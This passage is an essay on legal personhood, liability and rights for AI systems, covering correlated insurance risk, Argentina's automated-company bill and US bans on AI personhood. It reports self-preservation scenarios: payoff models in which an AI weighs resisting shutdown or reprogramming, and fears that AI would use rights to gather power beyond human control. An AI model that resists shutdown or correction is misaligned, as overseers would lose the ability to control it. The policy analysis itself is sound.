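Many AI entities also run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. Insurance depends on accidents being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a €1,000,000 fire in a given year. That averages one fire a year. If the fires are independent, there will be four or fewer in more than 99.5% of years, so an insurer with €4,000,000 could nearly always pay.

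Suppose the robots share a hidden defect that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of making them all start fires. The average loss is still €1,000,000 a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and €1,000,000,000 in a year when the fires happen.

A common rule in insurance regulation requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but the worst year in 200. The shared defect is rarer than that, so the rule would require no capital for it, and a developer who halved the risk would get no credit. Zucca concludes that such standards can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

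The developer of the model is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but Zucca estimates that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells most of the risk to investors. The AI developer passes its risk to accident victims, who never had a chance to price it. Regulators require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model cannot pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would need to bear the full harm from defects in its model.

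Zucca would add up the liability of all entities under common control, but does not reject limited liability for AI entities. Developers would be liable for defects in their models and have to hold capital to pay for them. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they prevent insolvency. These proposals answer much of the 2017 paper's objection, but do so by making the people and companies behind the AI pay. The EU's new product liability directive already imposes much of this liability, but does not require manufacturers to hold capital.

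### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government put some of these ideas into a bill in 2026. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the bill would replace a 1972 company law. It would introduce "automated companies", which Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes as businesses that operate with AI and need no employees. It would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on rules written into software and recorded on a shared digital ledger.

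Argentina's planned AI-run companies became known in English as "non-human corporations". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, they could sign contracts and hold assets, and could have human shareholders but would not need any. Even the DAO, the most autonomous form, would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, the person who sets it up, who would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

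iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) describes the same draft differently, as one that let AI make a company's administrative decisions without requiring a responsible human. Both accounts could be right if the promoter was liable only for debts from setting the organisation up. In that case, a neighbour whose house burned down three years later could claim only against the organisation's own assets. The creditors of the Tin Council were in much the same position.

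Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

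On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced a change that would require every automated company to have a responsible person, either natural or juridical. The company's management would have to include at least one juridical person competent to control automated systems. Bullrich wanted control that was "concrete, physical, human", so that someone would still be responsible when one of these companies caused a disaster.

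The change responds to the central worry of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant but may not resolve it. If the responsible person can be another company, that company could also lack the money to pay. A duty to supervise an AI system is also different from a duty to pay its debts, and Bullrich had not yet presented final wording. The announced change would not solve Zucca's two problems either, because it would not combine the liabilities of companies with the same owner or make the developer of a model they share liable. In September President Javier Milei was still promising AI companies "limited liability" at the United Nations and to business audiences, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026).

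The bill appears to have stalled. It was still before the Senate's general legislation committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), and iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. Milei then called Congress into a special session for December. Diario Panorama's *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias durante todo diciembre* (2026) explains that Congress may debate only the subjects on an official list during that session. The list in Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) does not include the company-law bill. On 3 December Milei added two more bills, on carbon credits and on tax breaks for investment, according to Slucki's *Milei envió dos nuevos proyectos a extraordinarias con bajas impositivas* (2026). Unless he also adds the company-law bill, Congress cannot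 debate it before the new year.

### A company run by AI is not an AI person

Under Argentina's bill, the legal person would be the company, not the AI system that runs it. The company could replace one AI model with another and keep the same contracts, money and debts. If the AI system were the legal person, a court would first have to decide which system owed a debt. Developers can copy a model, update it or run thousands of instances at once, and it is unclear whether the original, the copies or the updated version would owe it.

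The liability-shield objection applies to both arrangements, because each puts a separate debtor between the victim and the people who profit. The objection that nobody is behind the entity applies less to an ordinary company, which has shareholders and directors. Argentina's first draft reduced that difference by making shareholders optional and, according to iProfesional, requiring no responsible human.

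The two arrangements differ most in what they would do for the AI system. When an AI system runs a company, the company owns the money in its account, and the system has no property or rights of its own. If the agent that mishandled the wholesaler's orders had been running such a company, a court could dissolve the company and pay the wholesaler from its assets without deciding whether anyone may delete the agent.

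## Legal rights for AI systems that might be wronged

Dissolving a company run by an AI agent could get the wholesaler paid, but it would not satisfy the person who had talked with the agent every day and thinks deleting the agent would wrong it. No court today would hear that claim, because the agent cannot sue and nobody can sue for it.

### Protecting something that cannot sue

When a rights holder can't plead its own case, someone else usually does so for it. Parents sue for infants, and two office-holders act for the Whanganui River. In 1925 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British India, wanted a Hindu idol to have its own representative in a family's dispute over where to keep it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that such rulings mainly rearrange people's rights and duties, by naming caretakers who can sue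 on the object's behalf.

A legal system can also let anyone bring the claim. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights and lets any person or community call for their enforcement. When the government of Loja province widened a road and dumped the rubble in the Vilcabamba River, two residents sued on the river's behalf. They did not have to prove any loss of their own, and a court in the province ruled for the river in 2011.

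Open standing would suit an agent whose owner is dead, since nobody would have to appoint a guardian first. But it would be easy to misuse. A company could sue on behalf of its own model to block a regulator's order to withdraw it. Two strangers could also sue on behalf of the same agent and ask for opposite things.

Animal welfare law places duties on people, and inspectors or prosecutors enforce them. The animals themselves have no standing. Alexander and colleagues note that animals are legally objects even where a law exists to protect their welfare. So a moral patient can have legal protection without being a legal person. A legislature could make it an offence to delete a long-running AI agent without keeping a copy, and the agent would still be property.

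Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already has a private rule of this type. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) reports that the company recently banned abusive behaviour towards its models. The ban binds Anthropic's users, and it is up to Anthropic to enforce it.

It is hard to know what a law protecting AI systems should forbid. A vet can usually tell when a dog is in pain, but nobody knows whether retraining an AI system is bad for it, or whether anything can be. Naaman and Pasquale argue that better tests alone will not settle this, because people will still have to decide whether a given result amounts to consciousness.

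### The case for rights

Animal welfare law forbids cruelty to a dog but lets its owner have it put down painlessly. An AI system whose interests mattered as much as a human's would need stronger legal protection.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that such systems are possible. If two beings deserve different moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Silicon parts and a factory origin are not relevant differences in themselves. An AI system that matched a human in every relevant respect, such as what it could feel and plan, would therefore deserve the same consideration. The argument is hard to fault as applied to possible systems, but it can't be used to determine whether the wholesaler's agent is one of them.

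*Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers AI systems whose moral personhood is debatable, meaning that people can reasonably believe either that they are persons or that they are not. If lawmakers wrongly refuse them rights, people may enslave and kill beings who matter as much as humans. But if lawmakers mistakenly give full rights to machines that have no interests, a rescuer might leave a human in a burning building to save those machines. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

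Alexander and colleagues try to avoid the dispute over moral status. They ask which legal classification would keep the law coherent, so that its rules do not contradict each other or depend on ad hoc exceptions. They compare three options for advanced AI systems:

- **Object.** The system remains property, as it is now.
- **Fictional person.** The legislature creates a juridical person connected with the system, chooses its rights, and can take them away.
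- **Legal identity.** The state recognises the system as a person in its own right, much as it recognises a newborn by registering the birth. The system would have rights that the state could not withdraw, which for humans include life, due process and freedom from slavery.

Alexander and colleagues argue against treating every future system as an object, largely because of how they expect people to behave. They think owners of humanlike robots will want to marry them, free them or leave them money, and nobody can do these things with an object. Making the robots juridical persons would solve some of these problems but create others, and their rights would last only as long as they suited public policy. Alexander and colleagues think a hybrid of person and property would be worse, and point to the law of slavery, which they say produced extreme incoherence and ultimately war. They tentatively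 conclude that today's chatbots should stay objects and that legal identity may be best for a small class of future systems with humanlike abilities.

This conclusion seems too quick, because legislatures often deal with a new problem through a narrow statute. Many American states let an owner leave money in trust for a pet's care, even though the law treats the pet as property, and a similar trust could pay for an AI companion's servers. Coherence is also a poor guide to what anyone deserves, because a legal system could be coherent and still treat every machine as property, including machines that could suffer.

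### Rights with an off-switch

Several prominent people in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, oppose AI rights because they fear that rights would stop humans from shutting down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could grant AI systems rights and still let humans shut them down. The state can dissolve a juridical person, so Alexander and Simon consider the harder case of an AI system with rights like a human being's, including a right to continued existence.

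Switching off a program does not necessarily destroy it. If someone stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, it can later resume where it stopped. Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system reversibly, from a kill-switch, which deletes it. Deletion would infringe the right to continued existence. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary hospitalization. Suspension might even harm the system less than detention harms a human, who has to live through it and loses that part of their life.

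When courts balance one person's rights against another's, they look for the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose. A suspended AI system is no danger to anyone, so a government could nearly always justify suspending one but would find it much harder to justify deleting it.

The system would also be entitled to a fair procedure. A monitoring AI without rights would suspend the system immediately on detecting specified signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore it, and an agent the system had chosen in advance would represent it. Treatment might include compulsory retraining, which the courts would scrutinize closely. The board would have to review the case periodically, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

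This approach would work well in the wholesaler's case. A court could pay the wholesaler from the agent's account, then store the agent instead of deleting it.

Alexander and Simon add that rights could make a system less likely to resist being switched off. Suppose a system values its future at 100 and would have a 30% chance of escaping if it resisted. If it expects to be deleted, resisting is worth 30 and submitting is worth nothing. If it expects an 80% chance of resuming after a review, submitting is worth about 80. But if it distrusts the promise and puts that chance at 20%, submitting is worth only about 20, less than resisting.

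The argument depends on which rights the system has. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for protection from "any non-consensual external interference", which would rule out suspending a system against its will. Alexander and Simon's reply does not extend to a right that broad.

Alexander and Simon's conditions for personhood would also probably exclude an AI system that could suffer but that nobody could trust. They suggest that an AI person should be able to reason, keep its promises and act morally, and perhaps be sentient. As in the chimpanzee ruling, a possible moral patient would be denied rights because it failed as a moral agent. Such a system could still have the kind of protection that animals have, which Alexander and Simon accept does not depend on personhood.

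### The case against

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose both human-style and company-style personhood for AI. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI.

Some argue that a being deserves the same rights as a human only if it has a unified conscious life that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Even if these networks were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially as frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms.

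Alexander and Simon largely accept the objection for today's language models, which run as huge numbers of short-lived, overlapping copies. They think a robot with its own memory and hardware, which nobody could back up, might be easier to identify as one lasting individual. The objection therefore applies to personhood for current systems but not for every future one. It is also a weaker objection to welfare protection, because pain can be bad without belonging to a lasting self.

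Hoel and Aguirre would reduce that worry by using "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant similarly advise against building moral patients. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither would help a moral patient that already exists.

The other main objection to giving AI systems rights is about power. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that giving them rights inherently means losing control over them, because rights exist to protect freedom from control. If AI systems could vote, someone could copy them until they outnumbered human voters. The reply is that rights can be granted separately, as children and companies have many rights but can't vote. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests banning AI voting specifically.

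The off-switch argument only partly addresses the fear of losing control. A government could have legal permission to suspend a system but not dare to use it once AI systems owned a large share of the economy. AI Frontiers concedes that property and contract rights might help a rogue system gather wealth and power. But it argues that a sufficiently powerful system might do so anyway, and that a narrow ban, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would address the danger better than a ban on personhood. It also argues that denying AI systems any legal status could make it harder to give them reasons to behave well, though it admits that nobody yet knows whether legal status would weaken or strengthen human control.

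Hoel also expects AI systems to use almost any rights they have to press for more. They are easier than companies to mistake for people, and they can argue their own case. Companies have gained many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. Alexander and colleagues insist that a juridical person can never become a natural one, but their point is about legal categories and doesn't answer Hoel's prediction about politics.

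Hoel thinks the slide could begin in 2027 with companies run entirely by AI, which Delaware is considering and Argentina's government has proposed. An AI system in charge of a company could use the company's rights without having any of its own. The state could dissolve the company, as Alexander and Simon say, but the same system could then run another one. Hoel and Aguirre would instead require every AI system to be controlled by a natural person, to be registered, and to make decisions that humans can read in court.

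The security researcher Bruce Schneier is more worried about companies than about machines. His *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with the company's chatbot. Character.AI argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

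Schneier thinks AI companies want their systems' output to count as human speech when someone tries to regulate it, and as the machine's own doing when it hurts someone. Schneier would treat words that no person chose as a product and hold the company that built the model responsible for them. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) also fear that robot rights would shield companies from accountability.

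A duty not to mistreat an AI system would not shield its maker from liability. Dog owners pay for bites even though the law protects dogs from cruelty, and a legislature could likewise protect an AI system and keep its maker fully liable. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility of giving AI systems rights "just in case" they have moral significance. A right to free speech, however, would give companies another argument for resisting regulation, so Schneier's objection is a good reason to leave that right out.

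### Rights for the sake of human safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a case for AI rights that does not depend on whether AI systems can be wronged. They consider systems at least as capable as humans, with goals that partly conflict with ours. The owner of such a system has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system has a strong incentive to resist.

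They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose each side gets a payoff of 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (4 instead of 3) and against one that attacks (1 instead of 0). Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by staying peaceful.

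Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for civil wrongs. Humans might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and the two sides could make billions of smaller bargains. Suppose this trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from peace. Staying peaceful with a peaceful partner is then worth 8, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so with these figures, trade keeps the peace only if each side already expects the other to be peaceful.

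Trade also requires humans to have something worth trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems were better than humans at everything, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by paying humans to do less valuable work. This argument, based on the economic principle of comparative advantage, shows that trade could continue. It doesn't show that wages would be enough to live on, or that an AI system would value human work more than the land and electricity humans use.

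Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would keep the peace by itself. Humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would help one side only at the other's expense. Alexander and Simon disagree and think that when survival is at stake, only human-like rights may reliably produce cooperation. Salib and Goldstein's argument is stronger on enforcement, because a court can make someone pay an invoice but cannot undo a deletion. The right would be easier to enforce if AI systems were reversibly suspended instead of deleted, since an inspector could check that the stored copy still exists.

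Contract and property rights would also give AI systems something to lose. A system with money and future contracts has reason to fear a fine, whereas one that already expects to be deleted has little. This partly answers the objection that liability cannot deter a machine. But these rights would do little for AI systems as moral patients, because they don't depend on whether a system has feelings, and a system that suffered but had nothing to sell would gain little from them.

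### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have decided against AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) shows that North Dakota's law is not really a ban, because legislators replaced the prohibition in the original bill with a general definition of "person". The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations.

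The table covers three of these laws and two bills that were pending in June 2026. In every case, the AI system's maker, owner or user can still be liable.

| Measure | Operative words | Can the AI system itself be liable? | Can it hold rights as a person? | Room for protection without personhood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | No | No | Yes |
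| Utah, 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | No | No | Yes |
| North Dakota, 2023 | A general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes | Not expressly barred | Not expressly barred | Yes |
| Ohio bill | AI is not to count as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings" | No | No | Very little |
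| Missouri bill | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" | No | No | Very little |

Whether the bans on AI personhood in Idaho and Utah also rule out legal protections for AI depends partly on how many rights make a legal person. If one is enough, which Liebman describes as the orthodox theory, a ban might exclude even a single right against cruelty. If it takes a cluster of rights, the ban leaves room for a few protections. Protection still seems possible under these statutes, because both also deny personhood to animals, and both states punish cruelty to animals.

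According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. They would also declare AI systems non-sentient, which would remove the main reason for a law protecting their welfare. The Ohio sponsor defended being certain about this by citing the doctrine that only humans bear God's image.

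Supporters of a ban on AI personhood also want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. But AI systems cannot be sued now, so a ban adds little. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that a ban could even discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay when highly autonomous systems cause harm.

The Regulatory Review objects that these measures close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no provision for scientific review, though a later legislature can repeal a statute. More immediately, the measures stop judges from recognising AI persons case by case, as they might otherwise have done. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' powers, and the case was pending in June. The Regulatory Review would prefer laws that expire after ten years unless legislators renew them,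 or a standing committee like the one that advises the British Parliament on animal sentience.

The four enacted laws do not address whether an AI system may run a company. A state could therefore deny personhood to every AI system and still allow the machine corporations that Hoel and Aguirre fear.
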